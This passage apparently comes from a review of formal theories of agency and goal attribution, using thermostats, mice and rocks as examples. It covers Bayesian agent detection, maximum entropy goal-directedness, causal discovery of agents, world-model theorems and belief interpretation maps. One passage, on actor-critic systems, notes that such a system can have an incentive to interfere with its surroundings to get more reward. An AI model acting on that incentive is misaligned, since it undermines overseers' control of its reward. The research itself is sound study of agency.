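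The same calculation gives equal support to a goal and its opposite. If the thermostat wants to keep the room away from the set temperature, all ten actions are mistakes, and their average probability is the integral of ε¹⁰, which is again 1/11. This is the cancelling pair of minus signs that Armstrong and Mindermann described. An observer can break the tie by requiring ε to be less than a half, but that adds the assumption that agents are usually right by their own standards.

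In principle, one could avoid choosing a list of devices by including every device that a computer could simulate, each with a prior of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. Orseau and colleagues note that some of these programs work out the best actions for a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the code that does this. They also consider a prior that penalises slow programs. It would penalise devices, but not agents, for the time taken to compute the best actions, and almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest changing an agent's prior from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), where ℓ is now the length of its utility function. The change is reasonable, but someone has to decide how large it should be, and that decision determines whether a borderline system counts as an agent.

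Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Shared evidence usually brings scientists with different priors closer together, but only when the competing hypotheses predict different things. For the thermostat, the goal and the rule predict the same actions, so observers who disagree at the start will still disagree however long they watch.

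### A probability for every pattern

Orseau and colleagues' method requires someone to pick out the system first. Oesterheld (2016), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, avoids this by applying Bayes' rule to everything. He wants to state preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, for a world that consists only of physics. His worlds are cellular automata such as the Game of Life. A structure is any assignment of values to a finite set of cells, such as a glider, half a glider or a patch of empty cells. A utility function u assigns a number to each complete history of the world.

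The degree to which a structure has the utility function u is

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i),

where str@i means that the structure exists at time step i. Oesterheld includes the time so that identical structures at different times can have different utility functions. Otherwise, none of them could care about itself without caring equally about the others.

It isn't obvious how a utility function could make a pattern of cells probable, so Oesterheld imagines an entity that put the structure there to maximise u. The likelihood P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational entity with that aim would have chosen this structure. The prior P(u) is how plausible the goal is in itself, which Oesterheld suggests making higher for goals with shorter descriptions. The denominator P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) · P(u) over all utility functions, so the probabilities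 of a structure's possible goals add up to 1.

For example, suppose the region a thermostat occupies could hold any of eight objects, of which only the thermostat would keep the room at 20 degrees. An entity that wanted 20 degrees would choose the thermostat with probability 1. An entity with a constant utility function, which rates all histories the same, would choose it with probability 1/8. If these are the only two hypotheses and they have equal priors, the probability that the thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees is 1 / (1 + 1/8) = 8/9. For a lump of plastic in the same place, the probability of that goal would be 0 and the probability of indifference would be 1. The formula also handles goals that almost any object would achieve. Entropy rises whichever object is present, so an entity that wanted more entropy would have no special reason to choose a thermostat.

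The prior has to exclude contrived goals, such as the goal that the region contain exactly this arrangement of cells. An entity with that goal would certainly choose the thermostat, so the contrived goal explains the thermostat as well as the goal of 20 degrees does. But describing every cell of a thermostat takes many bits, so the contrived goal has a tiny prior. This penalty is weaker for small patterns. "These two cells are on" is a short description, so two cells that happen to be on might seem to prefer being on.

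Oesterheld then defines the welfare of a structure in a history h as its average utility, Σ P(u | str@i) · u(h), with the sum taken over all utility functions. If the goal of 20 degrees is worth 1 when the room stays at 20, and indifference is always worth 0, the thermostat's welfare in that history is 8/9. The value of the whole history is

Σ_i Σ_str Σ_u P(u | str@i) · u(h),

which adds up the welfare of every structure at every time. The thermostat, the heating system and each of their parts all have their own terms, so the same heater contributes to the total many times.

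This is close to what Wentworth asked for, since the formula starts from an unlabelled world and assigns utility functions to every subsystem. But nobody can compute it, even for a small cellular automaton. The infinite sum may diverge, or its value may depend on the order of its terms, though Oesterheld thinks one could still compare some histories term by term. The total also depends on how one agent's utilities compare with another's, a problem he sets aside. Calculating the likelihood requires a theory of rational choice, which is also in dispute. It is unclear, for instance, how much the imagined entity knows about the structure's surroundings. If the wires to the heater were cut, an entity that knew this would not choose the thermostat to warm the room, but one that didn't might. Oesterheld also worries that trivial structures with trivial preferences could dominate the total, which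 he can't check because the formula is incomputable.

He writes that in a purely physical world there is nothing but the structure, and "true intentions" do not really exist. We only imagine a real utility function and then use Bayes' rule to look for it. This makes 8/9 an unusual kind of probability. If someone says that a hidden ball is red with probability 8/9, we can uncover it and check. With the thermostat, we may already know every cell and have nothing left to uncover. The number is better understood as a score for how well a goal describes the structure, and the priors are part of the scoring rule.

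Such a score can still be useful, and Oesterheld offers his formula as a proposal that people may revise or discard if its results seem wrong. But a critic can ask why anyone's welfare should depend on a score that would change with the programming language used to measure simplicity. Dennett's position suggests a partial reply. It is a fact that some descriptions predict a system's behaviour and others don't, even though no goal is hidden inside the system, and he later defended the reality of such patterns in *Real Patterns*. This supports attributing a desire for warmth to the occupant, because no short list of rules would predict so much of what the occupant does. It gives less support for attributing one to the thermostat, because a short rule predicts everything the thermostat does just as well.

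### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how far a system pursues a goal instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. MEG applies to a causal model, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. An observer picks a variable D that might be a decision and a utility function U that depends on other variables, then checks how well they can predict D by assuming that the system sets D to try to maximise U.

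To make the prediction, the observer considers every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each one, there is a policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible, so the policy contains no assumptions beyond how well the system does. The observer takes whichever of these policies best predicts the system's real policy π and compares it with random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n) ) ]

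Here Pa_D stands for D's parents in the diagram, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that moves left or right when cheese is on one side. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing has ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. By the same calculation, a thermostat that is right 95 per cent of the time scores about 0.49 per action, and a perfect one scores 6.9 over ten actions.

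The score doesn't change when someone multiplies the utility function U by a number or adds a constant to it. Simpler methods lack this property. In one that MacDermott and colleagues consider, doubling the utility of cheese makes the mouse look more goal-directed. However, their score also stays the same when the multiplier is negative, so a system that minimizes U gets the same score as one that maximizes it. They suggest that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than random.

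MEG responds to some changes that measures of separation miss. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero when D has no influence on U, so cutting the wires between the thermostat and the heater reduces the thermostat's goal-directedness towards the room's temperature to zero, although its boundary is as good as before. Turning the dial can also change the score. Suppose the room is at 18.5 degrees and the dial is at 17 half the time and at 20 the other half. By McCarthy's rule, the thermostat heats only when the dial is at 20. No utility function of the temperature alone can predict when it heats, so the score is 0. A utility function of both the temperature and the dial predicts it perfectly and gives a score of 0.69. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG fully captures the goal-directedness of an agent that takes instructions only if the observer includes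 the instruction among the target variables.

Because the score compares a system with random guessing and not with a lookup table, a perfect thermostat gets the highest possible score even if a simple rule explains it equally well. Even drifting air can score as highly as a perfect mouse. Suppose the heater is disconnected. Let D be the temperature that the indoor air settles at, and let the target be whether heat then flows through the window. The air ends up warm when it is warm outside and cold when it is cold outside, and the flow stops in both cases. The air settles at whichever temperature stops the flow, just as the mouse goes to whichever side has the cheese. The two causal models have the same form, so "the air wants heat to stop flowing" also scores 0.69.

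MEG also doesn't distinguish between nested candidates. If the heater's output always follows the switch, an observer can use either variable as D and get the same score, so the measure doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the thermostat or to the heating system.

MacDermott and colleagues scored policies in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. Measured against the true reward, the optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it was two, three and four squares. Success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it, because more policies succeed. When they searched for the utility function that best explained each policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained this better. A system can therefore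 seem to have a more specific goal than the one it was trained on.

Random mistakes lowered the scores sharply. A policy with an error parameter of 0.1 scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At 0.5, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The search can miss the best utility function, so its results are lower bounds.

The largest difficulty is choosing the target variables. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner fits any policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's actions out of the target. But an observer who also leaves out the variable the system pursues will get too low a score. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a particular set of variables provides, and that finding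 little evidence doesn't show that the system has no goals. Computing MEG also requires trying out other policies in the same environment, so watching the system is not enough.

### The rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two objections to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which it describes as calling a system an agent if its goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. One is that the behaviour of a simple system can't be described much more briefly than it already is. In the simple model with one cold state and one warm state, the thermostat has only four possible deterministic policies, so two bits specify any of them, and mentioning a goal can hardly shorten the description. This helps to explain why the thermostat is a borderline case, and it suggests that the method can't reliably classify any system with so few options.

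Their other objection is that a system may do something perfectly by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody would call it an agent. Whether this counts against Orseau and colleagues depends on what the observer treats as the rock's output. If the output is the rock's movement, "it stays where it is" is a very short device description, and a goal can't improve on it. But if the output is the rock's size, and only one of a thousand possible sizes fits, then "it minimises the flow" predicts the size with probability 1, while a random choice predicts it with probability 1/1,000. With equal priors, the goal's posterior probability is above 0.99. MEG gives the rock ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, about the same as a thermostat that acts correctly ten times in a row.

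An observer can answer that equal priors are absurd here, because many rocks fall into many pipes and some will fit. If the prior probability that something selected this rock for its size is one in a million, the perfect fit raises it to only about one in a thousand. This is good reasoning, but it requires knowledge of how rocks get into pipes, which a program given only the present state of an unlabelled system would lack. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the rock from an agent by the fact that it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. An observer can't learn this from a record of what the rock actually did.

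## Agents as systems that respond to changed consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock in the pipe doesn't meet this definition, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit does. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew this, it would probably charge a different price. To apply the definition, an observer has to change the consequences of a system's actions and check whether its policy changes too.

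### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

In a causal graph of the thermostat room, arrows run from the heater to the air temperature and from the air temperature to the sensor's reading, because each directly affects the next. An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. For example, pressing a warm thumb against the sensor raises the reading without warming the room, even though a high reading is normally evidence of warm air.

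Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The heater's mechanism determines whether the unit heats or cools when the switch closes, and the switch's mechanism is the thermostat's policy.

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent. Replacing the heater, for instance, doesn't change how quickly the window loses heat. Agents are an exception, because an agent's policy depends on how the world responds to its actions. So an arrow from one mechanism to another is possible evidence of an agent.

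### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, p and q.

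If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability of success is

0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Changing either p or q reverses these figures, and changing both restores them.

| Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
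|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the change, so the experimenter can keep p and q fixed over many trials and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square on a single trial wouldn't test its policy, because the mouse would already have made its choice.

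The experimenter finds the arrows by holding all but two variables fixed, varying one of the two, and checking whether the other changes. When the cheese is moved from usually being on the right to usually being on the left, a mouse that knows this switches from going right to going left, so an arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. Changing the ice also makes the mouse switch, so another arrow runs from the ice mechanism to the decision rule. Training the mouse to go left changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows run from the decision rule to either mechanism.

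Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to feed the mouse, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so it must have cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Now suppose a conveyor belt carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse should then stop responding to where the cheese is, because its choice no longer affects where it ends up.

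Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it remains when the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the variable that the system seems to care about, and disappears when the system's choice stops having effects. The arrow from the cheese mechanism meets both conditions.

A second algorithm labels the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of it. A utility is something an agent wants for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here the mouse's choice is a decision and getting the cheese is its utility. The same experiments therefore show who is acting and what for, without anyone having to guess in advance which variable is the decision.

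The arrows in the graph don't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. A mouse that hated cheese would go left when the cheese was probably on the right and would switch when the cheese moved, so its graph would have the same arrows. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a similar example of two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. They define a utility as a function of the ordinary variables instead of as a separate variable. In their main definition, a system is an agent for a given utility function if its policy is the best response to every setting of the other mechanisms.

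This distinguishes the two mice only if we assume that agents do well by their own standards, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of opposite rewards remains. An indifferent system also counts as an agent, whatever its policy. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

### The thermostat and its designer

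Suppose someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room when the switch closes. The thermostat still closes the switch when the room is cold, which now makes the room colder. Its policy hasn't adapted, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooling unit would probably have made a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent.

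The same test gives similar results for reinforcement learning. Once engineers freeze a trained policy, it generally doesn't adapt when its actions have new effects. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent even though the finished policy usually doesn't. The room's occupant counts as an agent even if we ignore any creation process, because they can adapt when someone tells them that the unit now cools the room.

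A thermostat and heater together are no more an agent than the thermostat alone. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how a simpler model summarises a more detailed one, parts whose mechanisms never respond to other mechanisms can't combine into a non-trivial agent. The sensor, switch and heater are such parts because they all follow fixed rules.

The definition also seems to exclude drifting air, which neither Markov blankets nor maximum entropy goal-directedness excluded. Suppose the heater is disconnected and someone fits a heat pump in the window, so that heat stops flowing when the room is 5 degrees warmer than outdoors. The air then settles 5 degrees above the outdoor temperature, so it appears to adapt in order to stop the flow. But the air also responds when it can't affect the flow. If heat enters at a constant rate whatever the indoor temperature, a higher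 rate still makes the air warmer. The arrow from the flow's mechanism to the air's mechanism therefore isn't terminal, and the air isn't an agent.

A slightly more elaborate thermostat would pass this test. It could run the unit for a few minutes each morning, measure whether the room got warmer or cooler than it does with the unit off, and choose its switching rule accordingly. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, this thermostat would adapt without its designer's help. Unlike the simpler thermostat's policy, its policy depends on what its actions do, so it counts as an agent, though it may seem odd that so small a change is enough.

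Including the designer in the system explains why the ordinary thermostat is suited to keeping people warm. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But the same reasoning applies to a doorstop, which its maker would have shaped differently if doors were different. It even applies to the rock if someone chose it to fit the pipe. If we could always include the creation process, almost every manufactured object would be part of an agent.

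It is also unclear where the creation process ends. The designer may have followed instructions from a company, which was responding to its customers. Observers can set this boundary without noticing when they choose how long to run the experiment, because a longer experiment includes more of the creation process. An observer who replaces the heater with a cooling unit and waits an hour will see no adaptation, but one who waits five years may find that the manufacturer has released a thermostat for cooling units.

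Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show that the labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the method labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings its utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the model leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility that the blueprint serves.

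Kenton and colleagues find all three models reasonable and accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame. Including the designer therefore mostly turns the problem of drawing the boundary into the problem of choosing variables. This still helps, because experiments can answer the remaining questions once someone has chosen the variables. But if the variables include the designer's plan, the method labels that plan as the decision, which suggests that the designer, not the thermostat, has the preference for warmth.

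### One agent or two

The same dependence on variables appears inside a single learning program. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor picks an action with a high predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies the actor and the critic as separate agents. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. Neither utility is the reward itself, even though the whole system learns to obtain reward.

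For example, suppose the system chooses between two buttons. The left one warms the room and earns a reward of 1, and the right one earns nothing. The critic has learned to predict 1 for left and 0 for right, so the actor presses left. Then an electrician swaps the wires. If the critic's predictions stay the same, the actor keeps pressing left. Once the critic learns to predict 0 for left and 1 for right, the actor switches to the right button. The actor responds to the change in the wiring only through the critic.

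This matters for predicting what such a system will try to influence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out a plausible model of such a system in which only the critic was an agent. A standard analysis of that model implied that the system had no incentive to influence the reward, which is wrong in any practical sense. Kenton and colleagues' method shows that the model left out an agent. They also suggested a simpler model, containing only the action, the resulting state and the reward, in which a single agent pursues the reward.

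They didn't explain why the simpler model was legitimate, but Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that it is. It makes the same predictions as the detailed model under corresponding interventions, and the action is always a best response for obtaining the reward. So we can correctly describe the program either as two agents that don't want the reward or as one agent that does. Someone asking whether the system will interfere with its surroundings to get more reward needs the simpler description, while someone repairing the critic needs the detailed one.

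### What the experiments assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms, which people don't do. The method can still detect a decision under weaker conditions, but it may then also label non-decisions as decisions. These conditions require the model to include the agent's goal or an intermediate step towards it, and the goal must matter enough to affect the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them.

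The method also assumes that separate agents have separate utilities. Suppose one occupant controls the dial, another controls the window, and both want the room at 20 degrees. The method treats them as one agent because terminal arrows connect both decisions to the same utility. Kenton and colleagues report this mistake for a model of a robot helping a person, and hope that a later version will correct it.

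The method can also miss an agent that can reach its goal only by influencing another agent's policy. For example, an employer might pay a bonus that benefits only an employee, hoping the employee will work harder. If the bonus has no other effect on what the employer wants, the method labels the bonus a chance event.

It is often hard to be sure that the system knows about the change. A mouse that hasn't yet learned that the cheese has moved looks just like a mouse with a fixed habit. If an unfamiliar system fails to adapt, it might not be an agent, or it might not have noticed the change or not care enough about it. We can also mistake a system that isn't an agent for one that is. If an engineer rewires a thermostat whenever the heater changes, someone could describe the rewiring as informing the thermostat, even though the engineer worked out the new policy. Avoiding this mistake requires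 a distinction between giving a system information and changing its policy, which is easy to draw when a person is told something but harder in a bare description of particles.

Wentworth's program could easily carry out any intervention in a simulation, but it would first have to choose the variables and decide which of them are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the method because people have to label the mechanism variables by hand. This criticism is especially serious for a simulation of physics, because every piece of the room obeys the same physical laws, and those laws never adapt to anything. The mouse's decision rule is a pattern in the state of its brain, so it becomes a mechanism only when someone decides to treat it as one. The same choice arises for the thermostat's dial. If its position is an ordinary variable, the thermostat follows one fixed rule that takes the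 dial into account. If it is part of the mechanism, turning the dial gives the thermostat a new policy.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes or no, so the thermostat that tests its unit every morning gets the same answer as the person who bought it. But they concede that interventions may distinguish true goals from false ones better than their own measure does. For instance, if the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that likes the right-hand wall and a mouse that likes cheese will both go right, but they will behave differently if someone moves the cheese.

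### What an adaptable agent must know

Kenton's definition requires an agent to know very little. The mouse on the ice only needs to know whether p and q are on the same side of a half. It should go right if they are, and left if they are on opposite sides. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if a system adapts well to a large range of changes, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment.

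A version of the mouse example without ice shows how the proof works. The mouse picks a side and gets the cheese if it is there. The cheese starts on the right with probability 0.9, but the experimenter announces that they will move it to the left with probability r. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9 · (1 − r), which falls below 0.5 when r is above 4/9. A mouse that always chooses well will switch sides at r = 4/9. An observer who sees the mouse switch at this value can calculate the original probability as 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9. A mouse that believed the probability was 0.8 would switch at r = 0.375 and would choose the wrong side when r is between 0.375 and 4/9.

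Richens and Everitt extend this to larger environments, where the switching points determine the probabilities and the causal graph for all the variables that affect the utility. The result holds for all but a few finely balanced cases. If the agent makes small mistakes, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to them, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem covers only tasks like predicting or betting, in which the agent's choice doesn't affect the environment. It also assumes that the agent knows what has changed and adapts without further training. A frozen policy that could adapt this way would pass Kenton's test by itself, so a frozen policy can still be an agent.

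Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals in an environment that stays the same. Suppose an agent can achieve any sequence of up to n subgoals, with a probability of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines every probability P of moving from one state to another under a given action, with an error of at most

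√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the mouse that moves as intended with probability 0.75, an optimal agent with n = 101 gives an error of at most about 0.06. If the agent is only half as successful as an optimal one, the limit rises to about 0.09.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of two goals. For example, the mouse could attempt 100 moves to the right and aim either for at most r to succeed or for more than r to succeed. When r is small, the second goal is easier. An optimal mouse changes its choice when r reaches about 75, which shows that its moves succeed about three-quarters of the time. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the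 agents learned to achieve longer goals.

They also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about these probabilities. Such an agent can do well by knowing which action is most likely to succeed, without knowing how likely. The thermostat is even simpler than such an agent. As both papers on world models point out, the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that a good regulator can follow a deterministic rule, which could be to do the same thing in every situation. It does not prove that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, although people sometimes cite it as proof of that.

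The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can observe the environment's whole state, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for the same conclusion without that assumption. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions as well as a planner would.

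Richens and colleagues contrast inverse reinforcement learning, which needs a model of the environment to find the goal behind a policy, with their own method, which needs the goals to find the model. Wentworth's program would already have the environment but not the goal, which both world-model theorems assume the observer knows.

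## Reading beliefs and goals into internal states

A planner and an enormous lookup table can follow the same policy, so telling them apart requires looking at their internal states, which aren't labelled as beliefs or goals. Byrnes had guessed that Armstrong would want a function from brain states to beliefs and preferences. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) worked out the conditions such a function would have to satisfy for beliefs.

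### The consistency condition

Virgo and colleagues describe a machine by its internal states, its inputs, and the probability γ(y′ | y, s) that it moves from state y to state y′ when it receives input s. An interpretation of the machine has two parts. The interpretation map ψ assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over a hidden condition h of the outside world. The model κ(h′, s | h) gives the probability, under the machine's supposed assumptions about the world, that the hidden condition changes from h to h′ and produces the input s.

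If the machine is in state y and receives s, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief

b(h′) = Σ_h ψ(h | y) κ(h′, s | h) / Σ_{h,h″} ψ(h | y) κ(h″, s | h).

The interpretation is consistent if ψ assigns exactly this belief to every state the machine could move to, and if the same holds for all other states and inputs. An observer then gets the same belief either by letting the machine move and looking up the new state's belief, or by looking up the old state's belief and updating it by Bayes' rule.

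The condition doesn't depend on the actual world, so a machine's beliefs can be consistent but false. In Friston's theory, by contrast, the model comes from the actual dynamics of the system and its surroundings.

### A thermostat with two internal states

Suppose a thermostat has only two internal states, "contact closed" and "contact open". A cold reading always leaves the contact closed, and a warm reading always leaves it open. In the model, the sensor is always right and the room stays as it is with probability 0.9 at each step.

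One possible map takes "closed" to mean certainty that the room is cold and "open" to mean certainty that it is warm. If the contact is open, the belief includes a 0.1 chance that the room will turn cold. When a cold reading arrives, the belief updates to certainty that the room is cold. The contact closes, and the map assigns that same belief to the closed state. The beliefs also match for the other three combinations of state and reading, so the map passes.

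Under a more cautious map, "closed" means that the room is cold with probability 0.8, and "open" means that it is warm with probability 0.8. This map fails because a cold reading from a perfect sensor should produce certainty that the room is cold. The table shows what happens under other models when the contact is closed and another cold reading arrives.

| Probability of cold assigned to "closed" | Sensor | Room | Updated probability of cold | Result |
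|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always right | usually stays as it is | 1 | passes |
| 0.8 | always right | usually stays as it is | 1 | fails |
| 0.8 | right 80% of the time | usually stays as it is | 0.92 | fails |
| 0.8 | right 80% of the time | cold or warm at random each step | 0.8 | passes |

In the third row, a second cold reading should strengthen the belief, but the contact is already closed and has no further state to move to. In the fourth row, earlier readings give no information about the present temperature, so there is no evidence to accumulate. The same thermostat can therefore be interpreted as certain about a room that changes slowly or unsure about one that changes at random.

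### Several beliefs or none

A device with more memory allows interpretations that differ more. Suppose it keeps one tally of cold readings and another of warm ones, both starting at 1. After five cold readings and three warm ones, the tallies are 6 and 4. The device may be estimating an unknown proportion of cold readings, in which case it expects the next reading to be cold with probability 6/10. Or it may assume that the proportion is either 75 or 25 per cent and be working out which. Each cold reading then multiplies the odds of 75 per cent by three, and each warm reading divides them by three. If the odds start even, two more cold readings than warm ones bring them to 9 to 1, so the probability that the next reading is cold is 0.9 · 0.75 + 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.7.

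Both interpretations are consistent in every state. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's internal dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether wider facts could, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

Other machines have almost no beliefs. Suppose each reading has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the thermostat's contact in the wrong position. After a cold reading, the contact could be closed or open, so both positions must have the same updated belief, and the contact's position carries no information about the room. Virgo and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite machine in which every state can follow every other state under every input. The result depends only on which transitions are possible, so a one-in-a-million chance has the same effect as a one-in-two chance.

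Since any real switch may stick, this result would mean that most real thermostats have no beliefs. This seems to be a flaw in requiring exact Bayesian updating. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate updating, but someone would then have to decide how much error to allow, just as they must decide how much leakage to allow across a boundary.

The condition is also too lenient in one respect. If a belief gives an input zero probability, Bayes' rule is undefined for that input, and any response by the machine satisfies the definition. An observer could therefore interpret a thermostat as certain that it will only ever receive warm readings, and in a permanently cold room, nothing the thermostat did would count against this interpretation. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a stricter definition could constrain these cases too.

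### Adding a goal

A machine with beliefs may have no goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals using partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. These are decision problems in which the agent can't observe the world's state directly and must act on its beliefs about it. A reward r(h, a) depends on the hidden condition h and the action a, and the model κ(h′, s | h, a) now allows actions to affect the world. The best policy π* gives an action for each belief.

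An interpretation of a machine as solving such a problem must meet two conditions. The beliefs must update consistently, and the machine's output ω(m) in each internal state m must be the best action for the belief assigned to that state:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo prove that such machines exist by building one from a POMDP that Sondik had solved in 1978.

The two-state thermostat is a simpler case. A closed contact turns the heater on. Suppose that heating warms a cold room half the time, an unheated cold room stays cold, and a warm room turns cold one time in ten. The reward is 1 for each step in a warm room, minus 0.1 for each step of heating, and the discount factor is 0.9. A warm room is then worth about 8.45 and a cold one about 6.73. Leaving the heater off for a step in a cold room would be worth only 0.9 · 6.73 ≈ 6.06, so heating is better. In a warm room, heating lowers the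 reward by 0.1 and doesn't affect the chance of the room turning cold. The interpretation therefore passes, because the thermostat takes the best action in both states.

If the reward is for cold instead of warmth, the best action in a cold room is to leave the heater off. The thermostat turns it on, so the interpretation fails. The definition excludes the possibility that the thermostat wants cold and acts as badly as it can, but only because it assumes that the planner is optimal. The thermostat's internal states provide no evidence for that assumption.

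The reward is also not part of the machine. Biehl and Virgo point out that the machine never receives it, and that neither the reward nor the hidden condition needs to exist physically. Consistency depends only on the machine's internal workings, so cutting the wires to the heater does not invalidate the interpretation. The thermostat keeps its goal but now has a false belief about what closing the contact does. It also keeps its beliefs about the room, as McCarthy wanted, although its maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero.

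McCarthy's own thermostat, which leaves the contact as it is between 19 and 21 degrees, is harder to interpret. If its internal state includes both the latest reading and the contact's position, a map based on the reading alone consistently gives it the three beliefs he ascribed to it (too cold, too hot and OK). At 20 degrees the belief is "OK", but the heater is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. Since π* gives only one action for each belief, McCarthy's three beliefs and one goal don't meet Biehl and Virgo's definition. An observer can repair the interpretation by supposing that the thermostat also wants to avoid wearing out its contact and has beliefs about the contact's position.

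### Attributing goals to behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore internal states and ask which goals and environments would make a system's behaviour optimal. They imagine coupling the system to a "teleo-environment", which responds to its actions with sensor readings and may produce a success that the system can't observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. If the system's policy is optimal, an observer may attribute to the system the goal of success and the belief that it is in that environment.

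Both the environment and the goal can vary, unlike in most inverse reinforcement learning. When attributions are based only on behaviour, a planner and a lookup table that behave the same way always receive the same ones. Interpretation maps may give them different attributions because their internal states differ.

Every policy is optimal for an environment in which success is impossible, so it is more useful to ask which policies are uniquely optimal for some environment. The technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that these are exactly the deterministic policies. A randomised policy can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of other policies and its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

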